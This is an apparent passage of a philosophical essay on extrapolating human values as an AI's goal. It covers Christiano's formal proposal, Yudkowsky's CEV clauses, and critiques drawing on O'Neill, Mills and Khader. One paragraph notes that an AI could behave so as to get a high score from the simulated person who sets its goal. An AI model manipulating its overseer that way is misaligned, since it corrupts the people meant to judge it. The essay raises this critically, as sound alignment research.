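3. We suppose that the person H describes can use T for as long as he likes. He can study ethics, simulate other people and work out what the AI would do in the world.
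4. When he has finished, he produces a number, and the AI acts so as to make that number as high as possible.

Since H and T are mathematical definitions, the number has a definite value even if nobody calculates it. The AI only has to reason about the likely result, not run the simulation, which would be impossible because it involves an unlimited computer. We can be fairly sure that a decent person would give torture a low number without simulating their thoughts, and Christiano hoped that an AI could reach the same conclusion.

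A reader challenged this in the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's short post introducing the proposal to other AI researchers. Suppose we give the AI a scrambled code from which only an astronomically long search could recover the brain scans. The definition still picks out the same person and the same number, but the AI can't tell from it that the person would object to torture. So an exact definition may be useless to an AI that can't work out what follows from it. The reply was that the AI could learn how people predict one another, or ask them. The reader doubted that we could explain to the AI what we meant by "torture".

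Christiano thought the proposal was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate way to control an AI. In the post, he said that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that an exact proposal lets critics make exact objections. He also thought people facing a possible catastrophe had good reason to leave the philosophy to someone "on a more relaxed schedule".

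### Isolation and drift

Improving the circumstances has an advantage over improving the agent. If we make Omar cleverer, we have to decide what kind of cleverness to give him, whereas if we give him a computer and plenty of time, he starts with his own mind and can decide for himself whether to change it.

But the circumstances can change him too. One reader of Christiano's post imagined a kidnapper who makes you spend the rest of your life on a moral question with an obvious answer, whether to cure a man of cancer. You might become mentally ill after ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Removing the parts of your brain responsible for boredom and resentment would bring back the problem of redesigning the agent.

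The reply in the discussion was that the person would not be stuck in a bare room. With unlimited computing power, he could first build himself a pleasant place to live, and then create companions by copying himself or simulating others. People on both sides of the discussion saw new dangers in this:

- He would have to organize a society of simulated people and keep everyone's values from changing for the worse, including his own. One reader thought this "far too hard for one person".
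- His first choices about his surroundings would affect his later ones, so a small difference at the start could lead to a very different verdict.
- He could make himself a perfect companion and never get around to the question.
- He would soon realize that he was hypothetical, which might change his views about how much hypothetical people matter. If his values were partly selfish, he might tell the AI to serve the simulated people instead of us.

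Isolation also protects the person setting the AI's goal, because the AI can't persuade or threaten him if he never hears from it. But he may want to simulate the AI to find out how it would behave, and the AI could then behave in whatever way would get a high number out of him. Some readers therefore wanted the first stage of the procedure to receive no input from the AI at all, though this also means that nobody outside can tell him he is going wrong.

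Slow changes add up over such long periods. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that the person's values change permanently in a way he would now regret. The chance that this never happens is about 90% over a hundred years, 37% over a thousand, and 0.0045% over ten thousand. These figures assume a constant risk and that nobody corrects the change. We could run a hundred copies of him and compare them, which would reveal random changes because the copies would come to disagree. But if solitude made every copy gradually stop caring about other people, the comparison would not reveal it, because the copies would still agree.

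We also can't forbid his values to change, since then he couldn't learn anything about them. Giving him more time doesn't help us tell which changes are drift and which are insight.

By O'Neill's test, improved circumstances can involve idealization as much as improved abilities can. No real person has spent ten thousand years alone with an unlimited computer, yet the verdict depends on somebody having done so. One alternative is for an AI to protect real people while they deliberate in their own time, and then do as they ask. Real people would then have done the thinking, but the AI would be present while they did it, so we would have to stop it from influencing their conclusions.

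### Why "no" should carry farther than "yes"

To guard against selves that present people could hardly understand, Yudkowsky proposed giving a verdict less influence the further the self was from the present person, and weakening "do this" much faster than "don't do that". He gave no formula, but if each step of distance halved the weight of a command and every four steps halved the weight of a warning, then after eight steps a command would keep 1/256 of its weight and a warning would keep a quarter.

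He reasoned that ruling out a narrow slice of the possible futures takes less influence than steering humanity into one. The narrower the slice, the less agreement a warning needs and the more distant the selves who may give it. Suppose Omar could do a hundred things with his land, and his distant self warns him against selling it to a firm that buries chemical waste. He still has ninety-nine choices. If the distant self ruled out ninety-nine, that would amount to a command to do the remaining one, and should have to meet the higher standard.

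But Omar has only two options this afternoon, so "don't sell" and "keep the farm" are the same advice, and the safeguard gives him no reason to trust one more than the other. If an AI gave "don't sell" more weight because it contains the word "don't", its decision would depend on wording, much as the philosophers' choices did.

The safeguard partly answers O'Neill's objection to idealization, although she did not discuss the safeguard herself. A verdict that Omar would accept after a short explanation assumes little that is false of him, and giving him the explanation can make even that true. A verdict that needs a vast intelligence is usually at a great distance, so it loses most of its power to command. The safeguard thus reduces our reliance on abilities roughly in proportion to how far people are from having them. But a distant warning depends on those abilities as much as a distant command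 does. We have reason to heed it only because we usually lose little by doing so, and that isn't always true. Heeding a warning against a new vaccine could lead to many deaths.

Distance also fails to identify drift. Suppose that after a thousand years of reflection Omar would sell because he no longer cared about his brother. The present Omar understands this and is appalled by it, so the distance is neither long nor short. Yudkowsky called the distance medium when a person would need long education and argument before the verdict became obvious in retrospect. Omar's case might count as medium, since selling would seem obvious to him once he had stopped caring. Christiano's procedure does not discount for distance. The AI pursues the final number however much the person has changed, unless that person decides to limit his own influence.

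When the verdict is too unpredictable or self-contradictory, Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to leave the question pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. He accepted that humanity's volition as a whole might be too chaotic to extrapolate, in which case the attempt "must fail visibly and safely". An AI that treated Omar's question this way would give him no verdict, and he would have to answer the developer himself.

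## Being more the people we wish we were

With more facts and more time to think, Omar might still be short-tempered with his brother. CEV's next clause supposes that he has also become more like the man he wishes he were. Yudkowsky included it because everyone has traits they would change if they could. He distinguished "human", what we are, from "humane", what we, being human, wish we were. He wanted the extrapolation to include both.

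### Ideals and idealizations

An ideal is a standard someone holds for how to be, whereas an idealization is a false description used as a premise. A nurse who wants to be more patient has an ideal, and she may know that she falls short of it. Managers who draw up a schedule that works only if nurses never lose patience have idealized the nurses, whether or not the managers admire patience. Similarly, a physicist who leaves out friction is idealizing, but doesn't think that surfaces ought to be frictionless.

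O'Neill worried about idealizations that also introduce an ideal. She noted that people often admire the independent, rational agents of liberal theory. A theorist who openly held up independence as an ideal would have to explain why it is better to need nobody, but nobody asks for that explanation if he just describes people as independent. O'Neill called ideals introduced without a defense "unvindicated".

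Yudkowsky's clause explicitly mentions the person's own ideal. But it still relies on a false description, because to find out what Fred would want if he were the man he hopes to be, we have to suppose that he already is that man.

### Fred and Steve

In one version of Yudkowsky's example of Fred's quarrel with Steve, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky did not think we would help Fred by murdering Steve for him. We can agree without imagining any change in Fred's character, because the actual Fred already rejects murder.

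In the other version, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. In fact, Fred hates Steve, and his talk of protecting people is a rationalization. He also believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes to grow into "a celestial being of pure energy" who hates nobody. He will eventually learn that celestial beings are a myth, but his wish to be free of hatred will keep getting stronger. If we extrapolate a Fred with less hatred, he repudiates the plan and is horrified by his earlier self. Yudkowsky concluded that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

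Yudkowsky didn't set out conditions for attributing this verdict to Fred, but we can draw four from his description:

- Fred holds the ideal now. If only the helper thought Fred should give up hatred, the verdict would be the helper's.
- The ideal doesn't rest on a mistake. Fred would keep it after learning that there are no celestial beings.
- The plan comes from the hatred. If Fred really wanted to protect people from Steve, he might still want to kill him after the hatred had gone.
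- The changed Fred rejects the plan for a reason the actual Fred accepts. We could also get rid of the plan by making Fred too listless to want anything, but that wouldn't tell us what he thought of it.

Robert Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* suggests a fifth. He argues that we should judge what is good for someone from a standpoint she could occupy without losing the concerns that make her who she is. Noggle can imagine events that would turn him into a Jesuit monk or a neo-Nazi, but he can't identify with the neo-Nazi, who cares about things he now opposes. Fred passes this test if he cares mostly about his family and his hope of becoming gentler. If he has spent twenty years planning revenge and cares about little else, he may not be able to identify with a Fred without hatred. Awkwardly, the test makes it harder to attribute a peaceful verdict to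 a man the more completely hatred has taken over his life.

By O'Neill's test, the verdict idealizes Fred, because it depends on the false premise that he doesn't hate Steve. But we can reach much the same conclusion from true premises. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he is planning to kill out of hatred, so he is about to do something he considers unjustified. We need to know Fred's real motives to make this argument, but we can make it without imagining a Fred who doesn't hate Steve.

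For other questions, the false premise does matter. Suppose Fred and Steve could survive the winter more comfortably by sharing a hut. A Fred without hatred might gladly agree, but the actual Fred would be spending months in a small room with a man he wants to kill. As with the angry squash player, a sensible advisor would take Fred's feelings into account and tell him to live somewhere else. Fred's ideal still gives him a reason to work on his hatred.

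### Whose ideal it is

A defender of the clause can reply to O'Neill that the clause does not impose anyone else's model of a good person. Fred becomes gentler in the extrapolation only because he hopes to be gentle. If his neighbor Olaf hopes to become more ruthless, Olaf's extrapolation makes him more ruthless, so neither man counts as defective by a standard he rejects.

Although this protects Olaf from other people's standards, his own standards can still harm others. Suppose that, out of pity, Olaf lets a poor tenant stay without paying rent. He has always thought pity a weakness, and if he felt less of it, he would evict her and be ashamed of having waited so long. Olaf meets the same conditions as Fred, so the reasoning that spares Steve also supports evicting the tenant. CEV has safeguards, since it acts only where many people's volitions agree, but we can't count the appeal to a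 person's own ideals as one of them.

Filling in the details of a person's wish can also bring back an outside model of a better person. Fred wishes he hated nobody. An AI could model such a Fred by weakening his memory of what Steve did, giving him sympathy for Steve, or dulling all his strong feelings. Each of these Freds would probably spare Steve, but they might disagree about whether to feed him. Fred's wish fits all three, so whoever chooses among them has to rely on some further idea of what a better Fred is like.

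Noggle explains why we have no neutral idea of a better character. A belief is correct if it is true, but we have no similar test for a character trait. If he became more spiritual, he might want a life of meditation, and if he became more worldly, he might want to leave philosophy for an MBA. To say which trait would be better for him, we would already need to know what makes his life go well.

It also isn't obvious why Fred's ideal should defeat his hatred, which is strong enough to have made him decide to kill. As Sobel notes, Michael Smith argued that theories in Hume's tradition provide no reason to favor a desire about one's own desires over whichever desire is stronger. One answer is that an ideal is more than a desire. According to Buss's *Personal ideals and the ideal of rational agency*, a person who holds an ideal endorses a way of being and assumes that it really is good. Fred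 sees gentleness, but not hatred, this way, which is why he has to tell himself that he is protecting people.

This answer fits the evidential reading better than the constitutive one. If Fred assumes that gentleness really is good, he assumes that he could be wrong about it. The constitutive reading, on which his attitudes make gentleness good for him, has to explain that assumption away.

Rosati thought that full-information theories mishandle the question of what kind of person to be, because they identify a person with her current motives. Fred can act better on his current motives if we tell him everything there is to know about Steve, but he also wants to know whether to keep those motives. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, counted personal ideals among a person's motives and argued that full information changes those motives for the better.

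Beaulieu is right that Fred's hope is a fact about his present psychology. But including it among his motives doesn't tell us how to weigh it, and if we weigh motives only by strength, his hatred may outweigh it. Calling the changes beneficial also requires a standard of benefit. If a change is beneficial when the fully informed person would want it, the argument is circular. If it is beneficial when it brings the person closer to her own ideals, we need something like Yudkowsky's clause as well as full information, since learning more about Steve might make Fred hate him more.

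Noggle's view gives Rosati some support. He allows that people may change their deepest concerns when they learn what an enhanced version of themselves would want. But he thinks someone who does this is deciding what person to be, more than finding out what is good for the person she is.

### Conflicting ideals and missing ones

Suppose that Steve crippled Fred's brother. Fred hopes to hate nobody, but he also hopes to be a man who stands by his family, which his people think requires taking revenge. The clause therefore supports two opposite verdicts. Yudkowsky recognized that a person's uncertainty about what kind of person to be may affect "hundreds or millions of other decisions".

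Settling each decision separately won't solve this. Suppose that a gentle Fred and a vengeful Fred would choose differently on a hundred later occasions, and that Fred is equally likely to become either. If an AI flipped a coin for each choice, Fred might drive Steve's family away in the spring and share his winter stores with them in the fall. Only two of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) possible sequences of choices would match either of the men Fred hoped to become.

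We could stipulate that Fred has resolved the conflict, but then we would have to say how, and resolving it might not be an improvement. Buss points out that we are all committed to being good friends, parents, neighbors, citizens and more, and she thinks our ideals limit how coherent we can be or should want to be. A man who never felt torn between his family and his neighbors might not care enough about one of them.

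Fred might instead have no ideal, because he has never considered what kind of man to be. The clause then changes nothing, and unless the other stipulations reduce his hatred, the verdict is that he kills Steve.

We can judge Fred's character even though he has no ideal of his own. Curzer (2023) argues that we don't need ideals to compare characters. We can say that justice is better than injustice, and that virtue is better than continence (doing the right thing while wanting to do something else), which is better than vice. So we can say that Fred would be a better man if he kept his hatred under control, without describing a perfect Fred. That may be a good reason to stop him. But Fred has never adopted our ranking, so we can't present the result as what he wants.

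A human helper could refuse. Yudkowsky said that he would not murder Steve in any case, because he does not have to help people in ways that conflict with his own ethics. An AI whose only goal was to carry out Fred's volition would have no separate ethics on which to base a refusal.

### Ideals formed under deprivation

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone has come to want little because little was available. Ideals can adapt in the same way. Lena has kept house for her husband's family since she was sixteen. She has no money of her own and eats after everyone else. She thinks a good wife wouldn't mind, and is ashamed that she does.

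If Lena were more the person she wishes she were, she would stop resenting the arrangement and want it to continue. We can attribute this verdict to her on the same grounds as Fred's. She holds the ideal now, it has grown stronger over the years, and it may not depend on any factual mistake. Her wish for a better share of the food comes from her resentment. Without the resentment, she would reject that wish as selfish, and she already calls it selfish now. Yet the resentment may be the only attitude she has that favors her own interests.

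O'Neill described habits of deference that become "second nature for the weak", and wrote that unjust institutions may have deformed people's capacities. The reply that the ideal is Lena's own would not satisfy her, since people's ideals may reflect unjust traditions. She would ask instead whether Lena could refuse to eat last. If Lena has no money and nowhere else to live, she probably couldn't, and her having learned to approve of the arrangement doesn't make it just. We can say this without deciding which of her attitudes are really hers, but it doesn't tell us what she would want, which a reflective procedure has to determine.

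We can't discard every self-denying ideal, because a nun may choose a life of service even when she has plenty of alternatives. O'Neill insisted that poor and dependent women are not irrational and can consent. If we treat Lena's ideal as a symptom, we risk classing her as defective, and O'Neill objected to idealization partly because it does this to people.

Suppose we give Lena an income and a room of her own for a year, then ask her what sort of person she wants to be. If she still admires the uncomplaining wife, we have better evidence that the ideal is hers. If she has given that ideal up, we might say that she has learned to value herself, while her husband's family might say that the money has spoiled her.

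This test also assumes that the person is an adult. *When is Non-Ideal Theory Too Ideal?* argues that work on adaptive preferences is itself idealized, because it considers only adults' needs and circumstances. Lena's nine-year-old daughter can't live alone for a year, and she is still learning what to admire, so who she wants to be like depends largely on who is teaching her. The paper warns that where adults' and children's needs conflict, this neglect will actively frustrate the children's. For example, if we leave the household as it is out of respect for Lena's ideal, her daughter will probably grow up with the same ideal.

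### Telling insight from manipulation

Carlsmith's example of a novel that turns altruists into egoists leads to the same kind of disagreement as Lena's year away. So does his example of a machine that induces bliss. People who spend time in it regularly come to believe that doing so is the highest good, because it sends their brains a very strong reward signal. Carlsmith supposes that this is no different in kind from what happens when people enjoy travel, good food or romantic love. Someone who now cares more about other things than about pleasure learns that the machine would convert him too. We could call the result an addiction that he would endorse, or say that he had been missing how good bliss is.

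One possible test for brainwashing is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. If an orator could convince Fred of anything, we have reason to discount what Fred believes after the speech. Carlsmith objects that people become attached to whatever town they grow up in, and we don't usually call that brainwashing. He also notes that the novel may pass the test, because it may work only through the particular things it says, though an altruist could still regard it as brainwashing. Moreover, we distrust the orator mainly because his success doesn't depend on whether what he says is true, but on the constitutive reading there is no independent truth about values for a better method to track.

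### Three ways to choose the procedure

We need some way to decide which changes count as improvements. Carlsmith considers choosing the procedure without reference to the person's attitudes, based on the person's actual attitudes, or based on the person's enhanced attitudes.

Full information is the most promising procedure that doesn't refer to Fred's attitudes. It corrects mistakes about means and leaves nothing about the world for him to discover. But it doesn't settle conflicts like the one between his hatred and his hope. To settle them we would have to add traits such as empathy or calm, and Carlsmith asks why a cool hour should count for more than a hot one. We can't answer that from the facts. We could borrow standards that work in science, such as a preference for simple theories. But if simplicity helps in science because the truth is often simple, that is no reason to prefer simple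 values where there is no truth to find.

Carlsmith gives Yudkowsky's clause as an example of using a person's actual attitudes, and he finds three problems with this approach. First, people may be divided about the procedure itself, as Fred is between gentleness and revenge. Telling them to settle this by the best procedure is like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to choose one by voting under the best system. Second, the approach gives a person's attitudes about how to change more authority than his other attitudes, without justification. Third, it makes those attitudes immune to correction. Someone might favor a procedure that locks in his beliefs early and never lets him learn that they are false. Normally we count a bad result against a procedure. If Fred found out that he could lose his hatred only by ceasing to care about his brother, he might reconsider what he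 had hoped for.

Perhaps a better-informed person would not choose such a procedure. Yudkowsky's proposal allows for this, because it considers what we would want to want if we knew more and thought faster. But we need a procedure to enhance our attitudes, so using the enhanced attitudes to choose that procedure is circular. We might instead require only that the person who comes out of the procedure approves of it, but Carlsmith thinks this is far too easy to satisfy. If someone brainwashed Fred into caring only about paperclips, the new Fred would approve of the brainwashing because it led him to make paperclips. Similarly, a convert to the bliss machine would approve of the machine, and Lena, once rid of her resentment, would be glad it was gone.

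We could also have other versions of the person check each step. But if ten copies of Fred must think about every step for a thousand years, why not a hundred copies, or a billion years? Carlsmith compares this to a game of naming the largest number.

These problems don't make all procedures equally good. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, and he thinks doing so really would be a mistake for him. Where his possible selves disagree, he thinks he has to choose which of them to listen to, and that in choosing he partly makes himself who he is. When a friend was distressed that his own enhanced self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self and the procedure that produced it.

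If someone told Fred that a gentler Fred would spare Steve, he could use that verdict in this way, and decide to try to become that man. An AI that acted on the verdict without asking him would make the choice for him. We may not mind in Fred's case, because Steve's life is at stake and we would stop Fred whatever he hoped to become. We have no such reason to choose for Lena. An AI could help her by offering her the income and the room, and leaving her free to go back.

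## Growing up farther together

Lena learned from the people around her to admire the uncomplaining wife. The other clauses of CEV change what she knows, how well she thinks and what she is like. "Had grown up farther together" also changes the people around her, by supposing that humanity has lived together for longer than it has. An AI would have to work out how that history would go, since it has not happened.

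Yudkowsky gave two reasons for the clause. The first was accuracy, since people predictably deal with other people, and a person extrapolated in isolation is a poor guide to anyone we might become. The second was that he wanted the extrapolation to capture the social influences that make people nicer. He admitted that social interaction is probably too complex to predict in detail, but thought individual volition was no easier. In both cases he wanted the AI to rely on what it could predict and to measure the spread in what it couldn't.

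These reasons can conflict, because people also make one another worse, and an accurate forecast would include that. Yudkowsky allowed humanity's volition to judge some social influences "not worth extrapolating", such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. But if we leave out an influence because it makes people worse, we describe a better history than the one we would forecast. The allowance is also circular, since the AI needs a history to work out humanity's volition and needs humanity's volition to select the history.

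Suppose a hundred households in a valley share an irrigation canal. Ten of them live at the upper end, own the gates and lend the other ninety their seed each spring. In return for water, the ninety clear the silt from the whole canal every winter without pay. Ines, a widow who lives near the lower end with two small children and a sick father, wants to change this rule. Tomas, who owns the gate above her fields, wants to keep it. An AI has to find out what the people of the valley would want if they had grown up farther together.

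### Power, dependence, exclusion and good faith

Yudkowsky's explanation of the clause mentions niceness and television but not debt, land or child care. The AI can't leave those three unspecified, because they affect what people come to want. If it leaves debt out of its simulated valley, the simulated Ines owes Tomas nothing when she argues with him.

| | The real valley | What the shared history might suppose | Omitted or replaced? |
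|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Tomas can close Ines's gate. | People influence one another only by argument. | Replaced. Ines can now contradict Tomas at no cost. |
| Dependence | Ines's children and father need her all day. | Everyone has time for the valley's long conversation. | Replaced. The model describes adults with nobody to look after. |
| Exclusion | The ninety have no say at the meeting that sets the rule. | Everyone's volition counts, and everyone has always had a hearing. | Counting everyone omits status. Supposing that Tomas has always listened to Ines replaces the truth. |
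| Good faith | Tomas calls the rule a fair exchange, and would do so whatever he thought. | People mean what they say and keep their word. | Replaced. |

The rule that everyone counts is the only one that really leaves something out, and O'Neill argued for a rule of this kind. People who place women or foreigners outside justice still expect them to follow reasoning, trade, negotiate and take part in complex institutions. O'Neill thought that relying on people's agency in this way while denying it "reeks of bad faith". She concluded that principles of justice must cover anyone we interact with or might interact with. The ancient Andeans and the Anglo-Saxons could leave each other out without bad faith, because neither could affect the other. Tomas could not do the same to Ines, because he relies on her to understand the rule and turn up with a shovel. By the same reasoning, an AI powerful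 enough to carry out humanity's volition would have to count everyone, because it could affect everyone.

We could also abstract from power, but that takes more than leaving it out of the model. The AI could run the history many times, with Tomas owning the gate in some runs, Ines in others and the whole valley in the rest, and keep only the verdicts that every run produces. "Don't let the canal burst" would probably be one of them, but the verdict about who should clear the silt would probably depend on who owned the gate.

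### Mills's list of idealizations

Charles Mills argued in *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005) that mainstream political philosophy routinely makes replacements like these, and that they help hide injustice. He used O'Neill's distinction and recommended abstraction, though he recognized that merely omitting race, gender and class would not help explain how they work. Brännmark's *Ideal Theory in Social Ontology as Ideology* (2025) sets out the six idealizations that Mills thought typical. Each corresponds to a choice that the designer of an extrapolation has to make, though Mills was not writing about extrapolation.

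| What theorists typically assume, according to Mills | The designer's choice | An idealized answer for the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Society consists of separate, equal individuals. | Whether to extrapolate people singly, by household or along with their ties to others | Ines decides as if nobody else ate from her fields. |
| People have unrealistic capacities. | How much memory, patience and reasoning to add | She can follow any argument about water rights after a night with a sick child. |
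| There is little or nothing to say about past or present oppression. | What the simulated people remember | Nobody recalls that Tomas's grandfather took the gates by force. |
| Basic institutions work as they should. | Which institutions the simulated society has, and how well they work | The valley's court treats lenders and debtors alike. |
| People can see how their society works, apart from some self-interest and the difficulty of the subject. | Whether to model beliefs that suit the powerful, and experience that only some groups have | Everyone knows how hard the winter work is. |
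| Everyone complies with just rules. | Whether people keep the agreements they reach | Tomas opens the gate on the agreed days. |

The first choice can hide problems. O'Neill described how writers on women's work shift between treating women as individuals, as wage-earners and as members of families. Women's low wages seem unworrying if we think of them as wives whom others provide for, and their dependence on husbands seems acceptable if we think of them as wage-earners. An AI might similarly find nothing wrong with Ines's working hours or her income if it treated her as an individual when it looked at her hours and as part of a family when it looked at her income.

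Mills thought that theorists who treat an idealized society as a model for the real one come to see the real one as a deviation from it, not worth studying for its own sake. He thought they also assume that the best way to reach the ideal is to start from it. Khader, in *How is Feminist Philosophy Nonideal Theory?*, replies that idealization doesn't have to lead to either mistake. The Marxist ideal of a classless society is extremely idealized, and it makes our own society look very far from ideal. She thinks the mistakes come from also believing that our society is already close to the ideal.

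*What (if anything) is ideological about ideal theory?* also argues that Mills did not show that the content of ideal theories must distort our thinking, and did not explain how their popularity would do harm. Brännmark points out that some researchers use highly idealized models to study inequality, and that we can make people look too rational just by leaving out their biases.

These are good objections to a general charge against ideal theory, but they are less reassuring for a designer of CEV. A philosopher who imagines a valley without debts doesn't change the real debts, and readers can ignore the theory. An AI that acted on the wishes of the imagined valley's residents would apply them to the people who actually owe the money, so the mechanism would be obvious.

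### True facts and the wrong question

Khader thinks people more often idealize without inventing anything. A child who idealizes his mother may be right about each of her good qualities, but he exaggerates them and overlooks her love for other people. Khader calls the political version "oppressive salience idealization". It depicts the world by emphasizing what members of dominant groups notice most, or what it suits them to emphasize.

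One of her examples is Eva Kittay's criticism of Rawls. Everyone depends on other people's care in childhood, and many of us will again later, but Rawls treated citizens as fully cooperating throughout their lives. He also counted income, but not care, among the primary goods. His principles can therefore take account of a carer's poverty, but not of her complaint that her society assigns no value to the necessary work she does. Kittay suggested that independence seems natural to people who don't do this work because someone else cleans their house and looks after their children.

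Khader argues that this kind of emphasis often does harm when we choose which problem to solve. For example, some people wanted to cut welfare to make women financially independent. They treated dependence on the state as the problem and failed to ask what jobs were open to poor women with children.

The AI's designers might similarly ask the simulated people of the valley how to share the water. They could discuss crops and flow rates for a century and agree on a schedule that is fair in every respect they considered. Ines wants to know who will sit with her father while she digs, but that question might never come up, even if every statement in the simulation is true.

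O'Neill's test deals with part of this. If the schedule works only for households with an adult to spare in January, it relies on something false of Ines's household. But the test applies only to conclusions somebody has reached, so it can't reveal that nobody asked about Ines's father. Khader's account is more useful here because it requires us to examine the agenda as well as the premises.

Her remedy is to look at the world from the perspective of the oppressed, which assumes that oppression is wrong. She defends this assumption by pointing out that other theories build in values too, and that "oppression" is no more morally neutral than "justice". This is awkward for CEV, because Yudkowsky wanted a result that did not depend on the programmers' own moral views. If the programmers give the lower households' concerns extra attention, they rely on their own view of who is oppressed. If they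 don't, they accept whatever emphasis is already in their data, and people like Tomas probably wrote most of the valley's records.

### Agreement found and agreement produced

The clauses on convergence and coherence seem to partly protect against a badly chosen history. If the history were arbitrary, people's extrapolated volitions might conflict, in which case the AI would hold back.

Yudkowsky defined coherence as strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, when these are predictable and consistent on the matter in question and no strong disagreement counters them. Coherence rises as more people agree or hold their wishes more firmly, and falls as more people disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. He wanted it to be easier to counter coherence than to create it. The AI should leave options open where the extrapolation diverges.

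But holding back can favor people who already know what they want. Ines resents the winter work, yet her parents taught her that the lower households owe it. Many of her neighbors are equally torn, while Tomas and the other nine owners know exactly what they want. Since Yudkowsky let a firm minority offset a muddled majority, the ten owners could keep the rule in force even if most of the valley would half like a change. Further enhancement might clear up Ines's muddle, but the result would then depend on how the AI had cleared it up.

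The enhancements might also produce the agreement. If everyone in the valley already wants the canal not to burst, the AI has found an existing agreement. If they would agree on a new rule once they all learned that the upper fields take two thirds of the water, a stipulation produces the agreement, but harmlessly, because we can tell people the figure and see whether they agree. But if they agree only after the AI has given them all the same patience, the same way of resolving conflicts and the same hundred years of friendly conversation, the agreement may reflect those additions more than the people themselves. To find out, we would have to remove the additions, singly and in combination, and see when the agreement disappears.

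### Simulations of people reflecting

Philosophers have begun to use computer models of reflective equilibrium to study convergence. In reflective equilibrium, a method associated with Nelson Goodman and Rawls, a person adjusts general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Critics have long objected that different people could follow the method carefully and end up with different views.

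Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, tested this with a model in which a simulated person starts from a set of judgments, C₀, and looks for a theory, T, and a revised set of judgments, C, that together score as high as possible on

Z = 0.55 × A(C, T) + 0.35 × S(T) + 0.10 × F(C, C₀).

A measures how well the theory accounts for the revised judgments. S measures how systematic the theory is, which depends on how many principles it has and how much follows from them. F measures how close the revised judgments are to the original ones.

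For example, suppose someone believes that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so it kills one worker instead of five, and that a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The principle that we must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone fits the first and third judgments but not the second. With these weights, the simulated person adopts the principle and decides that diverting the trolley is wrong. Someone with different weights might keep the second judgment and look for another principle.

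Freivogel compared pairs of starting points in 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments. Reflection increased agreement but did not lead to a unique result, and Freivogel concluded that the method allows several justified positions without allowing just any position. Two people can reach different results even from the same starting point, because the program sometimes finds several equally good adjustments and picks one at random. However, everyone in these simulations used the same weights, and each pair shared the same arguments, so they already agreed, in effect, about how to decide what to give up. Tomas and Ines might not agree about that, because Tomas might care most about having a simple rule, and Ines about not abandoning her judgment that nobody should have to leave a sick man alone.

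In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated people who consider cases one at a time. When a case conflicts with someone's rule, the person can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the rule, or change how closely a case must match the rule. Left to themselves, these people tended to diverge. Baumgaertner and Lassiter then gave them support, such as the same intuitions, the same initial rule and similar ways of handling conflicts. This limited the divergence, but even extensive support did not always prevent it. They concluded that when real communities agree, interaction between members probably helps.

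That supports Yudkowsky's decision not to extrapolate people separately. *Precedent and Interpersonal Convergence in the Method of Reflective Equilibrium* describes a model in which people also take account of how others have decided. It compares four networks, in which each person is linked to no one, two others in a ring, four others, or everyone. More links encouraged convergence but did not guarantee it.

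The result also illustrates how a shared history could produce agreement, since people who follow one another's precedents will tend to agree whether or not the precedents are good. In each of the four networks, everybody has the same number of links, much like the equal individuals on Mills's list. But in the valley, everyone has to deal with the ten owners, while Ines hears from Tomas and perhaps two neighbors. If precedents spread along these links, the valley might converge on whatever the owners decided first.

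CEV doesn't need people to agree about everything. In *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, Lohse (2024) studies a limited kind of agreement that Rawls had hoped for, using the same model as Freivogel. Citizens keep their different moral doctrines, but each finds on reflection that their own doctrine supports the same political principles. This is closer to what CEV requires, since the AI may act on a few points of agreement and leave the rest alone.

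Drawing conclusions about billions of people from any of these models would be rash. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the models use very simple sets of beliefs and usually leave out learning. They study language models, which can become more accurate by making their answers coherent, and prove that this works when the language model already approximates the source of the correct answers well. If something similar is true of people, a coherent verdict is good evidence only when the attitudes and history behind it were fairly good to begin with.

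### Doing without a common endpoint

*Positive Alignment*, whose authors include researchers at universities and AI companies, proposes AI systems that actively help people flourish without imposing one ideal of the good life. It compares an AI's possible behavior to a landscape with basins where it can settle. Some basins are failures, such as flattering or manipulating users, and others correspond to flourishing in different contexts. Users and communities would choose the goals, and many legitimate bodies would share oversight. The paper contrasts "consented guidance", in which people authorize a system to help them act on their own higher-order goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals.

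This approach doesn't require anyone to invent a common history for humanity. If the next valley wants to run its canal differently, an AI can help both valleys. But Ines and Tomas share a canal, and only one rule can govern it. If the community chooses the rule, we need to know who speaks for the community, just as O'Neill asked whether heads of families speak fairly for their wives. People's consent to guidance also means little if they could not have refused.

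### Whether Ines could refuse

O'Neill based justice on what people with limited capacities could consent to, rather than on what ideally rational and independent people would consent to or what people in possibly oppressive conditions do consent to. To apply this to an actual arrangement, we look at the aspects that someone could change, and ask whether the people it constrains could refuse or renegotiate them. The answer depends on their real abilities and opportunities, and on how many others depend on them.

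Suppose the AI reports that all hundred households would support the winter rule if they had grown up farther together. Free of debt and used to trusting one another, they would see it as a sensible division of labor, in which the upper households tend the gates and the lower ones clear the silt. The AI therefore decides to keep the rule, and Ines objects.

Nobody can stop silt from collecting, but people can change who clears it, who controls the gates and where the lower households borrow seed. If Ines stays at home in January, Tomas can keep her gate shut and refuse to lend her seed. She can't hold out for better terms, because her children and father eat what she grows. So her turning up each winter isn't evidence that she accepts the rule. The simulated Ines could have refused, so her agreement might well justify the rule in the simulated valley, but it doesn't justify imposing the rule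 on the actual Ines, who can't refuse.

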